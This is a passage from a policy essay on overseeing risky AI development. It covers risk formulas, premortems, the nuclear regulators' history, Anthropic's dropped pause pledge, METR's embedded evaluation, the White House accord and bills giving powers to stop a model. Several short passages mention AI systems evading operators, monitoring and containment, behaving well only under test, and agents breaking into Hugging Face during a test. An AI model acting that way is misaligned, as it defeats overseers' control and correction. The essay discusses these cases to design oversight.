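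A plan is a poor substitute for preventing the emergency. Britain held a large pandemic exercise in 2016 but had not acted on many of its lessons when COVID-19 arrived. A government could also use an emergency plan to justify taking more risk, by claiming to be ready for the consequences. An exercise is still a fairly cheap way to find out whether the officials on duty know whom to call, and whether that person can order a company to disconnect a data centre.

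### A formula that assumes an attacker

Security agencies often estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies this formula to AI. If there is a 20% chance that someone attacks a system, a 50% chance that the attack succeeds, and a loss of $10 billion if it does, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $1 billion.

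The formula gives a strange answer for self-inflicted risk. If nobody intends to attack, the threat is zero, and so is the risk, however poor the safeguards are. The Federation of American Scientists partly solves this by observing that weak oversight of a very capable AI system could turn the system itself into a threat. Officials could also add a second term:

risk = (threat × vulnerability × consequence of an attack) + (chance of an accident × consequence of the accident)

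If the system in the example also had a 5% chance of causing the same loss by accident, the total would be $1.5 billion. Officials who used only the first term would leave a third of the danger out of their assessment.

*Converging Risks* also gives policymakers five questions to ask about any proposal. The first is whether the relevant actor is a person, a person working with AI, or the AI system itself. Anyone who asked this about the American commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project would notice that the only dangerous actors in it are Chinese. The last is whether evidence of a danger will arrive in time to change course. The questions take little effort to use, but an official can easily answer them with a sentence of reassurance. The study drew on workshops with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded it.

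### Devil's advocates and imagined failures

Some organisations try to counter narrowed search and pressure for agreement by appointing a devil's advocate to criticise a plan. In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups that heard a devil's advocate did better than those that received an expert's recommendation without criticism. The results were weaker for a more elaborate method in which someone builds a counter-plan on opposite assumptions. Most participants were students working on business problems, so the finding is encouraging but not direct evidence about governments.

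People may discount criticism from someone who is only playing a part. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared a person who really disagreed with three versions of a role-played devil's advocate. The authentic dissenter stimulated better thinking than all three. In a related experiment, role-played dissent led people to produce more arguments for the view they already held. A crash programme would therefore do better to find an engineer who distrusts the system than to assign a loyal deputy to criticise it.

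Leaders can neutralise real dissent by treating it as a role. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed American escalation in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, later wrote that Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the resident devil's advocate. As the war expanded, they felt they had heard the other side, and Ball felt he had done his duty.

Sincere dissenters can also be wrong, as the American Air Force was in 1961, when its estimate of Soviet missiles was further from the truth than the majority's. A dissent channel in an AI programme will carry exaggerated fears as well as sound ones, and someone with technical knowledge has to tell them apart.

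Another method is to imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it as the "premortem". He wrote that it improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%, citing a 1989 article by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. Their experiments do not support such a strong claim, because they did not test whether people's explanations were correct. They found that people explained an event more fully and specifically when they treated it as certain, and that whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less.

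Klein and two colleagues later tested the method more directly by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it does not prove that they found the real faults.

The premortem suits self-inflicted risk because nobody has to argue that a failure is likely. A state could ask its officials to imagine that, two years from now, their own system has escaped control, and to write down how it happened. Some would probably write that a foreign spy had sabotaged it, so at least one round should exclude explanations that involve an enemy.

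### When a required section becomes a formality

The history of the arms control statements supports the objection that, under any of these designs, agencies will produce the required pages and carry on as before. ACDA alone spent 6,400 hours on the second set, roughly three people's work for a year, and much of that time went into arguing about what the law meant. If Congress required a section on American AI in the annual threat assessment, the agencies could write one paragraph about the importance of human control and reprint it every year.

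Specific questions make it harder for an agency to be vague about the dangers of its own programme. A law could require it to list every incident in the past year in which a government-funded system exceeded its permissions, with the date, the cause and the change made afterwards. The agency could still leave an incident out, but unlike a vague paragraph, an incomplete list would be a false statement that an employee or a company could expose. The agency's answers should also reach Congress before it votes on the programme's funding.

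Outsiders need to see the calculations as well as the conclusion. Reviewers of the planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas could challenge the official assessment because the Department of Homeland Security had to show its figures. Some details of an AI assessment would help thieves or attackers, so reviewers with security clearance would have to read a secret version. The experience of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggests that these reviewers would also need a legal right to see the developers' test records, and would need to be independent of the developers' goodwill.

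Even a dull routine can help a little. A member of the National Security Council's staff told Staats's auditors that the arms control statements gave officials one last chance to raise issues that other meetings might have missed. Similarly, an engineer with a doubt about a model is better off with an official form to record it on. The benefit is modest, but three people's work a year costs little compared with a single missile.

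### Estimating something that has never happened

Officials asked for an estimate may say they have nothing to base it on. The Manhattan Project faced this problem in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the project went ahead. The fullest surviving report, which Teller and two colleagues finished in 1946, reached the same conclusion with a wide margin, but they still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

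A wartime crash programme therefore examined the worst self-inflicted risk anyone could think of, but its reviewers were the bomb's own designers. Later designers' calculations were not always as accurate. The 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini was more powerful than expected, largely because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

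AI has no equivalent of the physics that reassured Bethe, so researchers often ask experts for their opinions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with an outstanding record on other questions put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case would make loss of control a national security priority, though they use that figure as a threshold for attention rather than an estimate of the risk.

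Engineers also break an accident that has never happened into smaller failures that have. Suppose a model tries to evade its operators in one test out of ten, the monitoring misses one attempt in ten, and the containment fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in 1,000 tests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a model capable enough to evade the monitoring may also be able to defeat the containment. If it always could, the chance would be one in 100, ten times the estimate that assumed independence.

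In 1975 the first big study of nuclear reactor accidents, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year of operation. Reviewers later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small coolant leak and mistakes by its operators. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of danger, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Although the overall estimate was unreliable, regulators could have used the study's ranking of possible failures to decide where to look.

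## Ways to give such an assessment power over decisions

Regulators had the Rasmussen study for more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident but did not act on its warning about small leaks. Acting on an accurate warning would often disrupt the recipients' deadlines or budgets, and they may have no obligation to do so.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA managers disputed the advice, the company's managers withdrew it, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. The engineers were right about the seals and the cold, but they had no power to delay the launch, and the officials who gave the final approval never heard about the dispute.

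### What an assessor can do with a warning

| Power | What the programme must do | How its managers can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| To publish | Live with public criticism | Withhold the evidence or wait for attention to fade |
| To demand an answer | Accept or reject the finding in writing | Accept it and then do little |
| To delay | Wait for a set time | Wait, then proceed unchanged |
| To veto | Stop until the assessor is satisfied | Put pressure on the assessor or replace him or her |

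The more power reviewers have, the more reason managers have to control them. Managers may tolerate a blunt reviewer who can only write reports, but if the reviewer can stop their work, they will try hard to choose who gets the job.

A veto also needs a threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now set such levels for themselves, a job that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr wanted to leave to democratic institutions.

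### Separating the promoter from the regulator

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. The conflict between these duties became public in 1972, at hearings on the emergency systems that flood an overheating reactor with water. Scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its assumptions about how well those systems would work. The official in charge of developing new reactors had also controlled the money for safety research, and had favoured a new type of reactor over studies of the existing ones.

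President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing civilian reactors, with 1,970 of the old commission's employees. Another 6,320 went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over research and the production of nuclear weapons.

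Congress made this change during an energy emergency, a year after Arab states cut off oil to the United States. The law was also meant to speed up energy research. *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a White House memorandum to Ford, lists an Energy Resources Council among the new bodies. A government under foreign pressure therefore strengthened the regulation of its own technology, although the embargo threatened its economy more than its survival.

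In a blog post about its own origins, NRC (2014) credits the separation of regulation from promotion with making oversight credible. Some independent evidence supports this. In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had miscalculated how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The Three Mile Island accident happened two weeks later, and a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC. Congress had given the regulator a veto, but most of its staff came from the old Atomic Energy Commission and brought their habits with them.

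The NRC had almost no authority over the weapons plants. The new energy administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, made plutonium for bombs and judged the safety of its own work, mostly in secret. Congress had removed the conflict of interest from civilian nuclear power but left it in the programme most closely tied to the Soviet rivalry. This fits the claim that emergency framings lead to neglect of self-inflicted risk, but secrecy and the lack of outside experts on weapons may explain it just as well. An AI regulator that could inspect commercial models but not a military crash programme would have the same gap in its authority.

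### A safety board that recommends

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an outside assessor of the weapons plants, two years after the Chernobyl disaster drew attention to ageing American reactors that made plutonium. The president appoints the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can inspect sites and demand information, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

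The board's main power is to make the energy secretary respond to its recommendations. The secretary must publicly accept or reject each one by a deadline, and then produce a plan for carrying out those he or she accepts. A secretary who finds that a recommendation costs too much, or would interfere with the supply of nuclear weapons, must report this to the president and Congress. If the board finds a severe or imminent danger to the public, the president decides what to do.

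Some recommendations led to physical changes. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium and other materials left over from weapons production were stored in unstable forms in tanks and containers. The department accepted the warning and made most of the material safer over the following years, but the work ran so late that the board issued a second recommendation in 2000. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people nearby to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The laboratory removed flammable material and improved its fire protection, but the board continued to question the building's strength.

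The department could also ignore the board or obstruct it. In 2019 the energy secretary rejected the board's recommendation on emergency safety at a tritium plant in South Carolina. A 2018 departmental order had restricted the board's access to information, and Congress had to change the law to protect that access. In 2025 the board lacked a quorum because vacant seats had not been filled.

The board began work in October 1989, a few weeks before the Berlin Wall fell. The department soon had much less need to produce weapons and could spend time on safety. The board's record shows that public recommendations can improve a secretive programme, but because of this timing it is poor evidence that they would do so during a race.

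### Anthropic's promise to pause

Some AI developers have made rules for stopping their own work. Anthropic adopted such rules in September 2023, promising not to go ahead with models whose dangers exceeded its safeguards. Anthropic had imposed this veto on itself, so it could also withdraw it, and it did so in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

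Anthropic gave up the pledge mainly because of its competitors. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected competitors to do.

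A second reason concerns pause rules in general. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching a higher danger level would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A rule meant to give assessments more power could therefore make them less honest. This is a strong argument against letting a company measure the danger when it would lose from a pause, but it does not apply to an outside assessor who loses nothing by finding a danger.

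Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

The new policy replaces the pledge with public goals, regular reports on risk, and commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic also promises to have at least one disinterested outside expert review some of these reports. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and only its own leaders can stop the work.

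Many of the competitors Anthropic worries about are American, so Congress could bind those companies with one law. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ideally judge the safety arguments of every relevant developer. Its policy change is therefore better evidence against relying on one company's promise than against a national veto.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the first arrangement. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits if the technology it will examine succeeds. Anthropic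 admitted that there were still no standards for evaluators' access or reports, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

The arrangement with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would have employee-level access and publish its results. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company under review. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models.

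Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

The first large test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing such methods could speed up the race. But competition also limited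 what the public could learn about a possible danger inside the company.

METR has the power to publish and something close to the power to demand an answer about redactions. It can tell the public that Anthropic is taking a risk, but it cannot make Anthropic wait. Anthropic also chose METR, and CNA notes that experts worry about independence for this reason.

### Auditors under the White House accord and state law

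The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September added another layer of assessment. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four parts: internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The controls are meant to keep models from hacking or unexpectedly getting into computer systems, so they cover a form of self-inflicted risk.

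The company's directors have the most power under this arrangement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the committee reviews the auditors' reports and enforces repairs. But the directors also answer to shareholders who may want an early release, and if the directors do nothing, the accord has no formal means of enforcement against them.

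The auditor's position is even weaker, because the company hires its own auditor and the one-page accord does not specify how much access the auditor gets. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but accountants have long worried about auditors who check their own work.

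The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but there is no legal penalty for missing one.

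Illinois has made safety audits a legal duty, as Crowell & Moring note, and California has passed laws to set up a process for validating AI auditors. Unlike a promise, a legal duty still binds a company that changes its mind. But an audit can affect a decision only if the auditor may examine unreleased models as well as written procedures, and if a bad report has consequences. A company that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one, though California's validation process may make this harder.

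Congress could weaken or strengthen these state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a leading federal bill would replace only state laws that are less strict than its own rules. A competing draft by Anthropic would override certain state laws, including California's.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has proposed that safety cases come before the training of the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator there must accept an operator's safety case before work begins.

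Writing the assessment before the model exists suits self-inflicted risk, because a model can cause harm before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test. But the assessment is difficult to write, because nobody can examine the model yet. A developer would have to argue from smaller models and show that its monitoring and containment would work even if the new model behaved badly.

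Developers write their own cases from their own evidence, so the proposal creates a veto only if someone else has the power to reject the case. A British military accident shows what can happen without a sceptical reader. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The contractor had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, but an official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. The defence ministry then set up a separate authority to regulate military aviation, which suggests that armed forces can accept independent regulation, at least after a disaster.

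### Government power to stop a model

In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to create a scheme for examining advanced models before release. An earlier draft provided for 90 days of access, but according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the final order provided for about a month. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

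The government can still act forcefully. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But the voluntary scheme lacks a standing rule for which findings must lead to a suspension and how companies can end one.

Several proposals would create such a rule. In The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei calls for an agency that could block or withdraw models, similar to the regulators that approve aircraft. He wants outside testers to examine loss of control as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

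The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because this power covers development, officials could act before a model reached customers. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, so the act would combine promotion and regulation in one department, two jobs that Congress separated for nuclear power in 1974.

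The American AI Security Act would give the first decision to the National Security Agency (NSA). According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model before release and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which limits how long a slow review could delay a release. The NSA would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but the list does not include loss of control. The bill would thus give a security agency real power over American models, but mainly to address misuse.

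Anthropic's draft bill covers a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring the danger to be imminent could defeat the bill's purpose, because officials may not be able to prove that a misaligned model is about to cause harm until the harm has begun. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

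| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor may see | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic | Internal evidence | Only the company's leaders |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what its risk staff see | None |
| White House accord | Each company | No set level of access | None for the auditor; directors enforce repairs |
| Safety case before training | The developer writes the case | The developer's evidence | Only if someone else may reject it |
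| American AI Security Act (bill) | Congress, which names the NSA | The model, with information on training and tests | Up to 60 days, then conditions on release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers may pay registered evaluators | The company and its most capable models | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

None of these bills had become law by early December. Lau and colleagues report that one sponsor was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would still require votes from about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

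Trump's Super Intelligence Force has an even clearer conflict than the Commerce Department. Its task is to keep America leading the world in the technology, and it must also report on the technology's risks within 120 days. One of its leaders is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose ordinary job is to get new technology to the armed forces. The force may still write a good report, but its members would have to recommend slowing the effort they are supposed to lead.

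### Emergency powers that expire

A different approach is to make the emergency itself harder to prolong. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a rising threshold for emergency powers after a terrorist attack:

1. The president may act alone for a week or two.
2. A simple majority in Congress can then continue the powers for two months.
3. The next two months require 60% of the votes, and the two after that require 70%.
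4. Every later extension requires 80%.

By the last stage, 21 of the 100 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman wanted to reverse the usual default. Under a 1976 American law, a president can renew a national emergency every year without a vote in Congress, and presidents have renewed one over Iran since 1979.

Congress could require an independent assessment before each vote on a crash AI programme. Officials would then need to persuade some opponents that the danger from the rival still justified the programme's own danger. An ordinary expiry date would be weaker. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

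Governments can avoid even a rising vote threshold by using ordinary powers. South Africa's constitution requires a 60% vote for repeated extensions of a state of emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead relied on a disaster law, under which a minister extended restrictions for two years without such votes. An American president could use the existing system for prioritising defence orders to run an AI programme. Companies also need no emergency powers to train a model, so expiry dates would do little about a race between them.

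Voting every two months is too frequent for a project like a data centre, and few contractors would invest if funding could end that soon. A yearly vote would be more practical for AI, but it would let a dangerous programme run for longer between assessments. If the rival threat were real and lasting, a minority could also end a programme that the country needed.

### Staff who report hazards

All these arrangements depend on information that only a few employees may have. In 1978 Congress added protection for nuclear workers to the law that had split up the Atomic Energy Commission. An employee fired for reporting a safety problem can complain to the Labor Department and may get the job back. Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

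Such protection is slow, because it begins after the employer has punished someone and may take years. It is also weakest in secret work, where a crash programme would be most dangerous. An engineer with access to secrets cannot take them to a newspaper and may have to rely on an inspector general or a congressional committee. A government could help by giving its AI safety assessor the necessary clearances and letting any employee contact the assessor directly.

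Staff can also have a limited power to delay work. At American nuclear weapons sites, workers may stop a task if they believe it puts someone in immediate danger. A similar rule in AI could let the engineer on duty interrupt a training run for a day while others investigate. Such a rule might have helped the Morton Thiokol engineers, but only if it had let them bypass their managers.

### A less careful rival

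If an American regulator halts a promising system for six months, a Chinese developer with weaker safeguards could use the time to finish a similar one. The veto could then raise the total danger even if it prevented an accident at home, as in the invented comparison of fast and careful programmes. Anthropic reasoned the same way about companies when it dropped its pledge. The objection is serious, and it is strongest when the lead is short, the rival really is less careful, and the pause does not slow the rival down.

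One reply is that regulation may not slow companies much. Abiri argues that companies benefit from clear rules, and points to environmental standards that encouraged electric cars. He also cites research in which environmental regulation had only small effects on competitiveness. But car makers had years to adapt to those standards, while an AI developer under a stop order cannot train its model at all, so the evidence supports steady rules better than sudden vetoes. Regulators can also be slow. After years of complaints about delay, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

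A government can also protect its lead without skipping tests. Licensing records described by Lau and colleagues show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. If officials believe a month matters, they could restrict such sales and spend the time gained on testing. The amount of time gained is uncertain because Chinese developers can smuggle chips, rent computers abroad or make better use of what they have.

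Reciprocal limits would address the objection more directly. If both countries stopped at the same point, neither would gain from the other's caution. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their shorter- and medium-range land-based missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. For AI, inspectors might count chips in large data centres, check power use, or examine records of training runs. Nobody has yet shown that such methods would catch a determined cheat without exposing valuable secrets. Training may also need less computing power as methods improve, so a limit could become easier to evade every year. The new channel between the United States and China for reporting incidents sets no limits, though it could help build trust.

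Pauses tied to specific findings would ask less of both sides. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities, stop if a model fails, and resume only when they have met a safety threshold. There are four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily under public pressure.
- They agree in advance to pause together.
- One auditor tests models from several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails.
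- The law requires the tests and the pause.

The NRC's order of March 1979 worked similarly, closing five reactors with a known fault and letting the others run. A narrow rule would delay an AI programme less than a general halt, and a rival might accept it because it would apply only after a visible failure. But a developer has reason to hide a finding that should trigger a pause, and a model may behave well only while people are testing it. Joint pauses also carry a legal risk, since Crowell & Moring report antitrust suits against AI companies over their alleged coordination to "pace" development. A law requiring the pause would probably remove that risk for American companies, but not for foreign ones.

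Congress could also give the regulator a veto and let the president override it. To do so, the president would have to explain in writing why the rival's progress justified the risk, and send the explanation and the original assessment to Congress. This would prevent a safety office from making a decision alone that could lose a war, and it would make one elected person responsible for taking the risk. This arrangement has not been tried on a crash programme for AI, and the president might override every veto, in which case the regulator could only force the president to explain the decision.
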